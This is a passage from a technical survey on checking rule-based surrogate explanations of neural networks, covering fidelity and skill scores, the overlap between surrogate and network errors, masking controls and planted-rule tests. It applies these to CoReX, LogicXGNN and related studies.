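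In *Generating Explanations for Conceptual Validation of Graph Neural Networks*, Finzel, Saranti and colleagues (2022) asked whether ILP could turn relevance scores for parts of a graph into rules that people can check against what they know. They used simple figures made of up to four coloured shapes, some vertically symmetrical and some not. Each shape became a node, with edges to the other shapes.

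Their examples for Aleph are sub-graphs, each containing some of a figure's shapes and some of the edges between them. The relevance of a sub-graph is the sum of the relevance of its nodes and edges. Suppose two circles at the same height have a relevance of 0.15 each and the edge between them has 0.40, for a total of 0.70. Two circles at different heights might total 0.40, and a single triangle 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first sub-graph is a positive example, but lowering the threshold to 0.25 makes the second one positive too.

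Aleph therefore learns what highly relevant sub-graphs have in common, not how to separate symmetrical figures from the others. These sub-graphs can come from both kinds of figure. The researchers state that the result is not a surrogate for a graph network.

In this study, the researchers had no graph network to explain and assigned the relevance scores themselves, according to what a person would expect of a good network. They gave high scores to horizontal edges and equal heights in symmetrical figures, and to diagonal edges and unequal heights in the others. Colour was supposed to matter little.

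Aleph recovered much of this from 216 sub-graphs. One rule required two related objects at the same height and covered 98 symmetrical examples. Another, for figures that were not symmetrical, required one object to lie diagonally from another. But the first rule also required a yellow object, although colour has nothing to do with symmetry. That rule was learned at a threshold of 0.25, which left few negative examples, so a chance difference in colour could help separate the two groups. A threshold that balances the groups helps, but it does not guarantee sensible rules. At 0.55, where the groups were most nearly equal in size, one rule contained only spatial relations, but another still relied on yellow and blue.

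Comparing the rules with domain knowledge is circular at this stage, because the scores used to learn the rules came from that same knowledge. The study was designed to compare rules based on human expectations with rules based on a real network's relevance scores, and it produced only the first set. It shows that Aleph can express ranked sub-graphs as readable rules, but it provides no evidence of what any network uses, or even of a pattern in naturally occurring data.

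### Rules for trained graph networks

*LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains trained graph networks using decision trees instead of ILP. The method builds its predicates from the shape of each node's surroundings, as far as the network's messages travel, and from whether certain values the network computes for the node are above a threshold. A decision tree chooses these values and thresholds by how well they predict the network's label.

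A predicate is true of a graph if at least one node has the right surroundings and the right pattern of numbers. A second decision tree combines the predicates into rules for each class, and other trees translate the predicates into properties of the input. In the paper's small example, six predicates reduce to the rule that a graph belongs to class 1 if it has a node with exactly two edges. The description of a concept comes from the nodes' features, so nobody has to look at examples and name the concept, as they do with CoReX's filters.

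The translation matters because of a weakness that Geng and colleagues found in earlier methods. These methods group sub-graphs into abstract concepts, learn rules about the concepts, and then show the user a picture of one sub-graph for each concept. The rules may fit the network well when applied to the concepts but not when applied to the pictured sub-graphs. Geng and colleagues therefore apply the rules to the sub-graphs the user sees and count how often the rules give the network's label. They weight each class equally and count an input as an error if it satisfies no rule or satisfies the rules of several classes.

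| Dataset | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail | LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 31.09% | 79.82% | 82.67% |
| BBBP | no rules | 50.00% | 85.32% |
| Mutagenicity | 38.98% | 65.93% | 81.36% |
| NCI1 | 9.61% | 60.04% | 73.81% |
| IMDB | 0.00% | 35.35% | 74.16% |

GraphTrail's score of exactly 50% on BBBP, a collection of molecules, shows why the check is needed. None of the sub-graphs in its rules was chemically possible, so no molecule could match them, and the method got every molecule in one class right by default and every molecule in the other wrong.

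LogicXGNN also handled three larger datasets on which the other two methods did not finish within 12 hours. Its agreement with the network was 87.39% on Reddit, but only 65.01% on Github and 59.71% on Twitch. With two classes of equal weight, always giving the same answer would score 50%, so the rules for Twitch describe that network poorly.

BAMultiShapes consists of artificial graphs classified by a known rule, much like the trains. A graph belongs to class 1 if it contains at least two of three shapes: a house, a wheel and a grid. With a tree of depth 5, the learned rules included the pairs house and wheel, and wheel and grid. At depth 10 they included all three pairs. This is good evidence that the method can find a pattern in the data. It is less informative about the network, because LogicXGNN's rules matched the network on only about 83% of this dataset in the main comparison.

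Geng and colleagues describe their explanations as faithful to the model's logic. The predicates are more closely connected to the network than spatial relations computed from polygons are, because they follow the paths along which the network passes information and include numbers it has computed. But the decision tree picks numbers that predict the label, and these may not be the ones the network's final layer depends on most. The method also builds its rules from training graphs that the network classified correctly, so the rules may miss systematic mistakes, and finding these is one of the main reasons to analyse a network.

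## Measuring agreement between surrogate and network

Fidelity is easy to calculate, but the same score can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on the inputs and on how accurate the network is. Rabold writes the measure as

fidelity = (1/|E|) · Σ I(*f*(*e*) = *g*(*e*)), summed over every input *e* in E.

Here E is the set of test inputs, *f*(*e*) is the network's label for the input *e*, and *g*(*e*) is the surrogate's. I is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they differ. This is the usual formula for accuracy, except that the network's label counts as the right answer.

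### Scoring a theory on fresh inputs

Suppose a network inspects wheel rims, and Aleph has learned rules for its label "defective". A careful test of these rules has six steps:

1. Collect inputs that neither the network nor Aleph has learned from.
2. Run the network on them to get the reference labels.
3. Turn the inputs into facts with the same detectors, definitions and cut-offs as before, since a new cut-off would change what the predicates mean.
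4. Apply the rules and count the matches separately for each of the network's labels.
5. Compare the result with a simple baseline.
6. Give an error margin.

Here are invented results for 1,000 rims:

| | Network: defective | Network: sound |
|---|---|---|
| Rules: defective | 12 | 4 |
| Rules: sound | 8 | 976 |

The rules agree with the network on 12 + 976 = 988 of the 1,000 rims, so fidelity is 98.8%. By class, they match 976 of the network's 980 "sound" labels (99.6%) but only 12 of its 20 "defective" ones (60%). The 60% is the relevant figure for judging how well the rules explain why the network rejects rims.

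A baseline exposes the same problem. Calling every rim sound would already give a fidelity of 98.0%. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, turns this comparison into a score:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's disagreement with the network) / (baseline's disagreement with the network).

A skill of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and a negative value means the surrogate does worse than the baseline. Burger measures disagreement as the average squared difference between two probabilities. If the outputs are 0 or 1, this is the share of inputs on which the labels differ, so the formula also works for rules. The rules for the rims disagree with the network 12 times and the baseline disagrees with it 20 times, so the rules have a skill of 1 − 12/20 = 0.4.

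The margin depends on how many inputs a figure is based on. The 60% is based on only 20 rims, so its 95% margin is roughly 39% to 78%. A perfect score also has a margin. If a surrogate agrees with the network on all of 400 fresh inputs, the true disagreement rate could still be about 0.75%.

### Why accurate models agree anyway

A network and a set of rules that are both good at a task will agree most of the time, even if the rules have nothing to do with the network. Let *a* be the network's accuracy on the true labels and *b* the accuracy of the rules. With two classes, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If the network gets 5 of 100 inputs wrong and the rules get 10 wrong, they can disagree on at most 15. In general, agreement is at least

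1 − (1 − *a*) − (1 − *b*) = *a* + *b* − 1.

Agreement exceeds this minimum only if the two make some of the same errors. Each shared error removes two disagreements, so the share of inputs that both get wrong is

(fidelity − (*a* + *b* − 1)) / 2.

In the example, the minimum fidelity is 0.85. If fidelity is 0.89, the rules and the network share errors on (0.89 − 0.85)/2 = 0.02 of the inputs, so the rules reproduce 2 of the network's 5 errors. Researchers who publish fidelity and the network's accuracy therefore need to add only the rules' accuracy for readers to work out how many errors the two share.

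On the Picasso faces, a perfect description of normal faces would have a fidelity above 99% to each of the three networks. Each network was over 99% accurate on the 1,998 test images, so it made at most 19 errors, and the description would disagree with it only on the images it misclassified.

Such a description is a harder baseline to beat than always giving the same answer. The table compares it with the rules that Rabold and colleagues learned. The skill figures are upper limits because they assume that each network made the full 19 errors.

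| Network | Disagreements | Fidelity | 95% margin | Skill compared with a perfect description of the faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 8 | 99.60% | 99.2% to 99.8% | at most 0.58 |
| AlexNet | 19 | 99.05% | 98.5% to 99.4% | at most 0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 5 | 99.75% | 99.4% to 99.9% | at most 0.74 |

AlexNet's rule cannot have done better than the baseline. The other two might have, but if VGG16 made only 8 errors, the skill of its rule is also 0. One reason to expect low values is that, with correct facts, the rule for VGG16 and ResNeXt-50 accepts only normal faces, so it can make the same error as the network only if a detector has misplaced part of the face. The margins also overlap too much to say that the rule fits ResNeXt-50 better than VGG16.

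Models with similar accuracy can still disagree often if they make enough errors. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a surrogate, itself a graph network, that retained the original's performance. On three datasets, the two models made the same prediction in 93.5%, 80.3% and 82.8% of cases.

Models can make closely matching predictions for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines whether findings about open language models carry over to closed ones. It compares models from the Qwen, Llama, GPT and Gemini families on four classification benchmarks. Some models made similar predictions, but the parts of the input that caused those predictions differed sharply.

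### Agreement on the network's errors

The examples a network misclassifies are the best test of whether rules describe the network and not just the true classes. Finzel and colleagues report the following fidelity scores for CoReX. The Popper column gives the range across Popper's two search settings and, where they tried both classes as the target, across target classes.

| Images | Number | Disagreements with Aleph | Fidelity with Aleph | Fidelity with Popper |
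|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso, training | 500 | 7 | 98.60% | 86.63% to 87.45% |
| Picasso, test | 500 | 1 | 99.80% | 84.60% to 89.00% |
| Adience, training | 400 | 0 | 100% | 99.75% to 100% |
| Adience, test | 400 | 1 | 99.75% | 99.50% to 100% |
| Teapots and vases | 331 | 1 | 99.70% | 88.52% to 100% |
| PathMNIST, training | 496 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| PathMNIST, test | 496 | 1 | 99.80% | 99.40% to 100% |

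On the Picasso training images, the network made 7 errors and Aleph's theory disagreed with the network 7 times. The article does not show whether these are the same images. If they are, the theory classifies every training image correctly and reproduces none of the network's errors. If there is no overlap, it reproduces all 7 errors and differs from the network on 7 other images. Fidelity is 98.6% in both cases. The theory's accuracy on the true labels would distinguish the two cases, because it would be 100% in the first and 97.2% in the second (14 wrong out of 500).

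The Adience test images are much more informative because the network made 57 errors on these 400 photographs. A perfect description of the true classes would therefore have had a fidelity of only 85.75%. The theory for "female" disagreed with the network once, on the man whom the network had labelled female but no rule covered, so it reproduced the other 56 errors. With the true labels as the baseline, its skill is 1 − 1/57 = 0.98.

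The number of errors on the PathMNIST test images is less certain because the article's counts appear to contain misprints. The row gives 938, 230, 7 and 19, which add up to 1,194, but Finzel and colleagues sampled only 496 images. The fidelity score of 99.80% supports the smaller number, since it fits one disagreement in 496 but no whole number of disagreements in 1,194. The row would make sense if the network classified 238 cancerous and 239 healthy images correctly and mislabelled 7 healthy images as cancerous and 12 cancerous images as healthy. These counts match the sample's 250 cancerous and 246 healthy images. They also fit the row's totals of 945 and 951, if those are misprints for 245 and 251.

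On this reading, the network made 19 errors and the theory reproduced at least 18 of them. If the printed 7 and 19 are both correct error counts, the network made 26 errors and the theory reproduced at least 25. In either case, the theory follows the network's labels more closely than the true ones.

Such a test is imprecise when the network makes few errors. If a surrogate reproduced 5 out of 7 errors on fresh images, the 95% confidence interval for the share it reproduces would run from 36% to 92%. Explaining a very accurate network therefore requires a large test set, or one chosen to include more of the network's errors. A chosen set would give a better estimate for the errors, but the overall fidelity measured on it would not apply to ordinary inputs.

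### Images that Aleph had already seen

Reproducing 56 errors is less impressive if Aleph learned from those same images, as it seems to have done. Finzel and colleagues learned a separate theory from each sample and describe no further images for scoring. The fidelity scores also match the sizes of the samples that Aleph learned from. In the table above, "test" therefore refers to images that the network had not trained on, but that Aleph had seen with their labels.

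Bare facts could inflate the scores further, since a theory agrees with the network about any example it has memorised. The results suggest that these facts were not counted in the scores. They would have covered the teapot with the low-relevance spout and the misclassified man in the Adience photographs, but the theories covered neither.

The risk that the rules fit only the images they came from is higher for Picasso than for Adience. The main Adience rule for "female" covers 169 test photographs with that label and none of the 185 labelled "male". A single condition would almost never separate so many images by chance, even with the huge number Aleph could choose from. The Picasso theories consist of many narrower rules, which are more likely to fail on new faces.

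Popper's results are another reason for caution about the Picasso scores. Popper nearly always exceeded 99% on the other datasets but reached only 84.6% to 89.0% on these faces. Its 30-minute time limit may explain some of this gap. But the Picasso faces are the most important test of a method for finding relations, because only they require rules about arrangement.

A simple check would be to apply the theory learned from the training images to the test images, and the other way round. Both theories already exist, and each was learned without the other's images.

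Even with fresh images, CoReX's relevance-based facts may reveal part of the network's output. A baseline that uses only the number of positive concepts in each image could test for this. If it predicted the network's labels nearly as well as the rules did, their concepts and relations would explain little of the rules' agreement with the network.

The overlap is much smaller in the experiment by Rabold and colleagues, where Aleph had seen only 100 of the 1,998 images used to measure fidelity. Even if each rule fitted all 100 perfectly, fidelity on the remaining 1,898 images would still be 99.58% for VGG16, 99.00% for AlexNet and 99.74% for ResNeXt-50. These scores therefore reflect almost entirely images that Aleph had not seen, but they show little about the networks' errors. The Adience score shows more about errors but is a weaker test on unseen images.

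### Agreement on other kinds of input

Fidelity can also change when the inputs do, as in the scanner line example. For a local surrogate, it can even depend on the distance from the chosen input. Burger trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and chose 50 locations where the network was almost evenly divided between the classes. Around each location, Burger fitted a simple surrogate to 3,000 random points and tested it on 4,500 others. The average skill, relative to a constant prediction, was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.258 within a distance of 0.3 from the chosen location. Only about 4% of the test points were that close, so poor results there hardly affected the overall score.

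A local surrogate is meant to explain the network's decision on one example, so its fidelity should be reported by distance from that example. Rabold's weighting for the ancient graves, which gives nearby examples more influence on the choice of rule, could also be applied to the fidelity score.

Test inputs generated by a program may describe impossible cases. Burger generated variations on people's census records by adding random noise to five numerical features, including age, working hours and capital gains. About 73% of the variations broke a physical limit, for example by giving someone a negative capital gain. Preserving the correlations between features made no difference. A high fidelity score on such data would mostly measure how well the surrogate and the network agree on impossible records.

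Gaps can be larger when the source of the data changes. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to predict the matching closing bracket in sequences of nested brackets. They then simplified the attention layer that finds the earlier bracket to match. Even when they reduced the layer's internal vectors to as few as four dimensions, the simplified model gave the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from it.

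Another simplification made the layer attend to a single earlier position instead of several. The simplified model stayed close to the original except on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, where it did slightly better. Someone who studied only the simplified models could therefore have underestimated the network in the first case and overestimated it in this one. Friedman and colleagues also found gaps between simplified and original models when they trained models on Java code and tested them on other programming languages.

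These simplified models are altered copies of the original network that keep most of its parts. Rules learned from labels have no such connection to the network, so there is even less reason to expect them to agree with it on unfamiliar inputs.

*Faithful to What?* reports a similar test in which the surrogate is a separate model. A network learned to predict Californian house prices using data from the middle 80% of the income range, and a linear surrogate learned to imitate the network. The fidelity score has the same form as Burger's skill, with the network's average output as the baseline. It was about 0.65 within the middle range but 0.289 for the lowest tenth of incomes.

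For the highest tenth, it was again about 0.65, but the network's typical error had grown from 0.519 to 0.927, and the surrogate now predicted prices better than the network. Steady fidelity therefore does not guarantee that the network still works well on the new inputs.

The rules of an ILP surrogate can help in choosing unfamiliar inputs to test. The rule for VGG16 requires a nose above a mouth and any other part above the nose, so it would accept a face with a second mouth where the eyes should be. No Picasso image has two mouths, so the fidelity of 99.60% does not measure agreement on such faces. Making a few hundred of these images and running the network on them would show whether the rule still matches the network's labels.

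## Testing whether the network uses what the rules mention

Testing the rule for VGG16 on faces with two mouths would show whether it still predicts the network's label on unfamiliar images. Even a correct prediction would not show why the network gives that label. Finding out requires an intervention that changes only what the rule mentions. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), results from concept detectors are also only hypotheses until an intervention confirms them.

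### Masking the rule concepts in CoReX

Finzel and colleagues tested CoReX's concepts in two steps. They first zeroed every filter that was not relevant enough to enter the background knowledge and measured the network's F1 score. Then they also zeroed the filters that appear in Aleph's rules and measured F1 again. If the network relies on the concepts in the rules, the second score should be lower.

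| Images and target class | Irrelevant filters masked | Rule filters masked in addition | F1, irrelevant masked | F1, both masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso, training | 164 | 44 | 0.9921 | 0.2985 |
| Picasso, test | 162 | 31 | 0.9924 | 0.6689 |
| Adience, training, female | 8 | 10 | 0.9913 | 0.9437 |
| Adience, training, male | 8 | 9 | 0.9913 | 0.9896 |
| Adience, test, female | 5 | 10 | 0.8708 | 0.8079 |
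| Adience, test, male | 5 | 6 | 0.8708 | 0.8673 |
| Teapots against vases | 14 | 10 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Vases against teapots | 14 | 13 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| PathMNIST, training | 1,378 | 6 | 0.9873 | 0.9872 |
| PathMNIST, test | 1,367 | 7 | 0.9367 | 0.9367 |

The score fell in seven of the ten experiments, though in one by only 0.0001, and it never rose. Finzel and colleagues consider this strong but imperfect support for their hypothesis. They infer that the other relevant filters could not fully make up for the loss of those in the rules. They find most of the drops rather small, but not negligible given how few filters the rules use. They accept that their inference may not hold for the teapots and vases or the PathMNIST test images, where the score did not change although fidelity was above 0.99.

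If the networks classified images as the theories do, zeroing the filters would have had a much larger effect. A zeroed filter has no relevance, so its concept disappears from the facts. Without any of the rule concepts, no rule can hold, and the theory assigns no image to the target class. Outside Picasso, however, the networks still classified most images as before.

Even the Picasso results are hard to interpret. If half the images are normal faces and F1 treats these as the positive class, a network that labelled every image a normal face would score 0.667, almost exactly the score on the masked test images. If the network did this, it did the opposite of what the theory predicts. The 0.2985 on the training images fits the theory better, because under the same assumptions a score that low means the network missed at least 65% of the normal faces. The number of images given each label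 would show whether the network behaved as the theory predicts.

Picasso also had the most rule filters masked, 44 and 31 compared with 6 to 13 elsewhere, so its larger drops may partly reflect greater damage to the network. The Adience training images allow a fairer comparison because both theories have a fidelity of 100% and use almost the same number of filters. Masking the concepts in the theory for "female" lowered F1 by 0.0476, compared with only 0.0017 for "male". Two theories can therefore match the same network perfectly even when masking the concepts in one lowers F1 28 times as much as masking those in the other.

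### Redundancy, description and general damage

The unchanged scores have at least two other explanations, one of which is redundancy. Suppose a network labels an image a teapot when its total evidence exceeds 3, and two filters that both respond to spouts contribute 4 each. Masking either filter leaves 4, so the label stays the same even though the network is using the spout. The teapot rules used only 10 filters, and another 488 relevant ones were still active.

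The rules can also describe the images without including what the network needs. When Finzel and colleagues prevented Aleph from using the border artefact in the Adience photographs, it found new rules that covered all the previous examples except the outlier with the artefact. The network was the same, and only the concepts available to Aleph had changed.

A large drop is ambiguous too, since removing 44 relevant filters might harm the network whichever 44 they are. Further masking could separate these possibilities:

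| Filters to mask | The network needs the rule concepts | Other filters carry the same information | The rules only describe the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule concepts | large drop | little or no drop | little or no drop |
| Equally many relevant filters that no rule mentions | smaller drop | little or no drop | similar or larger drop |
| The rule concepts and every other filter for the same parts | large drop | large drop | little or no drop |

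For the Picasso training images, an experimenter could draw 100 random sets of 44 filters from the 304 relevant ones that no rule mentions. Each set should match the rule concepts in relevance, because the rule concepts mostly rank near the top. If masking such a set typically left F1 near 0.9, the network would depend on the rule concepts in particular. If F1 fell to about 0.3, masking any 44 similarly relevant filters would have about the same effect as masking the rule concepts. Finzel and colleagues report neither this control nor one with filters chosen entirely at random.

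Researchers have run similar controls on other kinds of explanation. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) concerns networks that score a set of nameable concepts and compute their answer from those scores. Removing the three concepts that contributed most to each prediction cut accuracy to 12.87%, while removing three random ones that also supported the prediction cut it only to 47.80%. Keeping only the top three concepts left accuracy at 79.16%, compared with 54.91% when keeping three random ones.

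The reverse test, which keeps what a rule mentions and removes everything else, suits logical rules particularly well because it tests whether what remains is sufficient for the label. Under a rule such as `teapot(A) :- has(A, spout)`, a spout is sufficient but may not be necessary, since another rule may cover teapots without spouts. Masking the spout tests whether it is necessary.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, search for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve a label on their own (sufficient sets) and the smallest sets whose removal changes it (necessary sets). For VGG19, a close relative of VGG16, one of their searches found an average of about 714 sufficient sets and 337 necessary sets per correctly classified cat picture. Some of these sets probably differ only because the 200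 concepts overlap in meaning. Still, a theory that names ten concepts may well have picked just one of hundreds of sufficient sets, and masking those concepts would change little.

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) control for the size of the disturbance. They replaced the output of one block of a network with its average, then repeated the test with the same changes shuffled among the block's channels. The shuffled change is equally large and is made at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed. In DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, the real change lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled one. In the smallest MambaVision model, the two changes lowered accuracy almost equally, so the drop is weak evidence of what those blocks compute.

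Their results also show how redundancy can hide a contribution. Removing all the MambaVision blocks of one type together did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of removing each one alone. Those were whole blocks rather than single filters, but redundancy could also hide a filter's contribution in the teapot network.

### What to put in place of a masked feature

Setting a filter to zero removes information about the image, but it may also push later neurons outside their normal range. Suppose a filter's activation *a* always lies between 4 and 6, and a neuron in the next layer computes 2*a* − 9. The neuron's value normally lies between −1 and 3. With the filter at zero it falls to −9, which no image could produce, and any change in the label may be due to this abnormal value rather than to the lost information.

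*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes two replacement values that stay closer to normal. One is the filter's average activation, which in the example gives 2 × 5 − 9 = 1, and the other is its activation for a different image. Both remove only what varies between images. Zero is an ordinary value for a single VGG16 filter because the network sets all negative activations to zero. But the Picasso training experiment zeroed 208 of 512 filters at once, a combination that probably never occurs in practice.

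Realistic values can also form an unrealistic combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's natural activations for one class all lie within distance 1 of the origin, and two images have activations at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the circle.

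Grant and colleagues found that several common intervention methods produce activations that differ from the network's natural ones. Some of these differences are harmless because they do not affect later layers. Others activate pathways that the network does not normally use, and these can produce the expected output for the wrong reason. As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a training penalty that keeps the altered activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the differences without making the intervention less accurate.

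With a concept detector, an experimenter can remove a concept without zeroing whole filters. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) subtracts the part of the activation vector that lies along the concept's direction:

*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*c*, *v*⟩ / ⟨*c*, *c*⟩) · *c*

For the nose detector described earlier, with *c* = (2, −1, 1) and *v* = (1.0, 0.5, 0.8), the fraction is 2.3/6 = 0.383. The new vector is about (0.23, 0.88, 0.42), and its inner product with *c* is zero, so the detector no longer detects a nose. But other directions may still carry the information, and the edit may disturb other concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that strengthening one concept in language models also shifted unrelated ones. Running all the detectors again after the edit would show what else had changed.

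Replacing a concept can be more informative than removing it. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) points out that a language model may infer a deleted detail from a related one, such as a person's race from their name, but is less likely to do so if the text states a different value. *Why Fake?* (2026) replaces concepts inside networks that detect faked images. It gives one input the concept values of another and measures how often the prediction then matches that of the second input. Giving a picture of a vase the concept values of a teapot in the same way would show whether the concepts in a theory are enough to change the network's label to "teapot".

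### Agreement without faithfulness

A surrogate *agrees* with a network if the two give the same labels. It is *faithful*, in the stronger sense needed here, if the network's output depends on what the rules mention in the way the rules describe. Several experiments from 2026 show that agreement and faithfulness can differ greatly.

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) compares two versions of a method for extracting concepts, one that ties the concepts to language and one that learns them from the activations alone. Both versions had the same accuracy, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer either. But on a score for how strongly deleting the concepts affects the classifier, the version tied to language scored 0.902 and the other scored 0.507.

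Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, set out three requirements: concepts absent from an input should not affect the output, the concepts present should be enough to produce it, and the effects of separate concepts should add up. To check the first requirement on photographs of birds, they set each of 112 concepts to "absent" in turn and recorded how much the output changed. A standard concept bottleneck model identified the concepts with 97.7% accuracy, but those actually present accounted for only 41.6% of the total effect. In a model designed so that absent concepts contribute nothing, present concepts accounted for 91.3%.

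The first requirement is too strict for some ILP rules. The rule for towers includes `not side_by_side(A)`, so a network that follows it should respond to an absence. The requirement for a surrogate should be that the network responds to the presences and absences that the rules mention.

In another experiment, Rountree and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the concepts in the training data for an aircraft controller. Concept accuracy hardly changed, but the share of the effect due to the concepts that were present fell from 97.3% to 71.6%. The accuracy of facts about an input is therefore weak evidence that the output depends on them.

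Their measurements apply to a new model built around a frozen network, so they do not show what the original network uses. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) has a similar limit. Its test leaves the network unchanged and subtracts concepts from a score reconstructed by the explanation, so the score falls by whatever amount the explanation assigned to those concepts.

### Moving the parts to test a relation

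Masking tests concepts, not relations, because it removes parts instead of moving them. Finzel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the spatial arrangement described in the rules contributes to the classifier's performance. Their evidence is that some rules pair a highly relevant concept with a less relevant one. But every spatial relation in CoReX needs a second concept, so the less relevant one may be there only to complete the relation.

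One of the paper's theories suggests that the arrangement of concepts matters little in at least one case. On the Adience test images, one rule gives the network's label as "male" if concept 259 is above concept 417, and it covers 144 images. Another rule for "male" requires concept 259 to be *below* concept 417 and covers 25. Together, the rules cover up to 169 of the 185 images with that label, so the presence of both concepts seems to be enough, unless the rules differ in the sign of the relevance, which the published list omits. Looking for such opposite pairs is a quick check that requires no new images.

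A proper test keeps the parts and changes their arrangement, as LIME-Aleph did with coloured blocks to create its examples:

1. Choose images that the rule covers and that have the matching label.
2. Move one or more parts, so that the relations change but every part remains.
3. Run the detectors again to confirm that the parts are still there, and compute the new facts.
4. Apply the rule to these facts to get its prediction.
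5. Run the network on the edited image and compare.
6. Repeat with an edit that moves the parts but preserves the relations, in case the editing itself changes labels.

The rule for VGG16 on the Picasso faces requires the nose to be above the mouth and some part to be above the nose. In the face from the discussion of positions, the eyes are at (80, 90) and (144, 90), the nose at (112, 125) and the mouth at (112, 165). If the second eye is moved to (112, 205), below the mouth, the nose is still above the mouth and the first eye is still above the nose. The rule therefore predicts "face", even though the arrangement is not a normal face.

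These are invented results for 100 faces:

| Edit | Rule's prediction | Network's label is "face" | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | face | 100 | 100% |
| All parts moved down by 10 pixels | face | 97 | 97% |
| Nose and mouth swapped | not a face | 1 | 99% |
| One eye moved below the mouth | face | 12 | 12% |

The second row rules out the editing as the main cause of the changes. The third has the same parts as before, so it shows that the network responds to their arrangement. But the last row shows that the rule has the wrong relation, since this network also needs the second eye near the top. The real rule's fidelity could not reveal such an error, because no Picasso image has this arrangement.

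CoReX's teapot rules predict which images should keep their label when mirrored. The rule with the widest coverage, 97 images, places concept 27 above concept 311 and should still hold after mirroring. The next rule covers 89 images and places concepts 30 and 9 side by side in a fixed order, so it should fail. If the network uses this left-right relation, images covered only by such rules should tend to lose their label, while the others keep it.

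We can't assume in advance that a network does or doesn't use the spatial relations the rules mention. In *Learning in the Machine* (2019), a convolutional network could still recognise features after the experimenters swapped two quarters of each image. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (2022) found that such networks can use fairly long-range spatial relationships, though how much they do so depends heavily on the dataset. The Picasso networks must use the arrangement in some form, but the teapot network doesn't have to.

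*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) avoids visible edits by generating pairs of pictures from the same patches, arranged to show different objects. A classifier can label both pictures correctly only by using the arrangement. The models that did well related distant patches mostly in their intermediate layers. That is a reason to look for relations in those layers, whereas CoReX examines only the last convolutional layer.

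### Networks trained on a planted rule

All these tests are easier to judge if the experimenter already knows what the network uses. The known rules for the graves, blocks and trains describe the data, and a network can reach 99% accuracy on such data without following them. So the experimenter first has to check that the network follows the planted rule.

The border artefact suggests an experiment with two networks. The experimenter trains network L on images in which the dark line decides the label and the direction of the spout is random, and network S on images in which the direction of the spout decides the label and the line is random. The experimenter then tests both on 400 new images, 100 for each combination of line and spout direction. L should label the 200 images with a line as teapots, and S should do the same for the 200 with the spout to the right of the handle. If they do,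 their labels agree on only half of the images, and the experimenter knows which feature each network uses.

The experimenter next gives both networks the 100 images from the border example, in which the two cues nearly always occur together. L labels 50 teapots and S labels 49, and they disagree on only three images. The experimenter then learns a theory for each network from these images, using predicates for both cues. If the two theories are the same, the method is describing the images. The method has found what each network uses if the theory for L mentions the line and the theory for S mentions the spout. None of the Bamberg experiments compares networks in this way.

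A planted rule can also expose faulty predicates. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) used artificial pictures of single objects in 36 classes, defined by shape, colour and texture. They trained detectors for these concepts from several sources, then classified the objects from the detectors' outputs, once with a classifier trained on those outputs and once with the correct rule.

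| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Learned classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the same task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same task, with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Visually different pictures | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Labels from CLIP, an image-and-text model | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

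Random guessing would score about 0.03, so the correct rule was nearly useless with Grounding DINO's labels. The learned classifier was still perfect because it could use any information in the outputs, whatever their names. On ordinary photographs, even random, meaningless directions in a network's activations gave competitive accuracy when there were enough of them.

Aleph could learn a theory using a predicate called `spout` that responds to something else, and the theory might still have excellent fidelity. In a planted-rule test, the experimenter should therefore apply the planted rule to the extracted facts before learning a theory. If the rule predicts the network's labels badly, the predicates do not mean what their names suggest, and readers should not interpret a theory written in them by those names.

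## Weighing fidelity against short, readable rules

A theory can have accurate predicates and agree closely with the network but still be too long to read. Resolving the last few disagreements usually takes extra rules, and removing rules usually creates new disagreements. Rabold calls this the fidelity-interpretability trade-off and considers it inherent in explanations, because simplifying a network's behaviour always loses some of its complexity. The amount of fidelity lost by keeping a theory short depends on the data, the ILP system and a few settings.

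### Rule length, predicates and tolerated errors

The most direct setting is the maximum rule length. Aleph's default of four literals allows a head and three conditions. The rule for VGG16 on the Picasso faces has eight literals, so the default limit would have excluded it.

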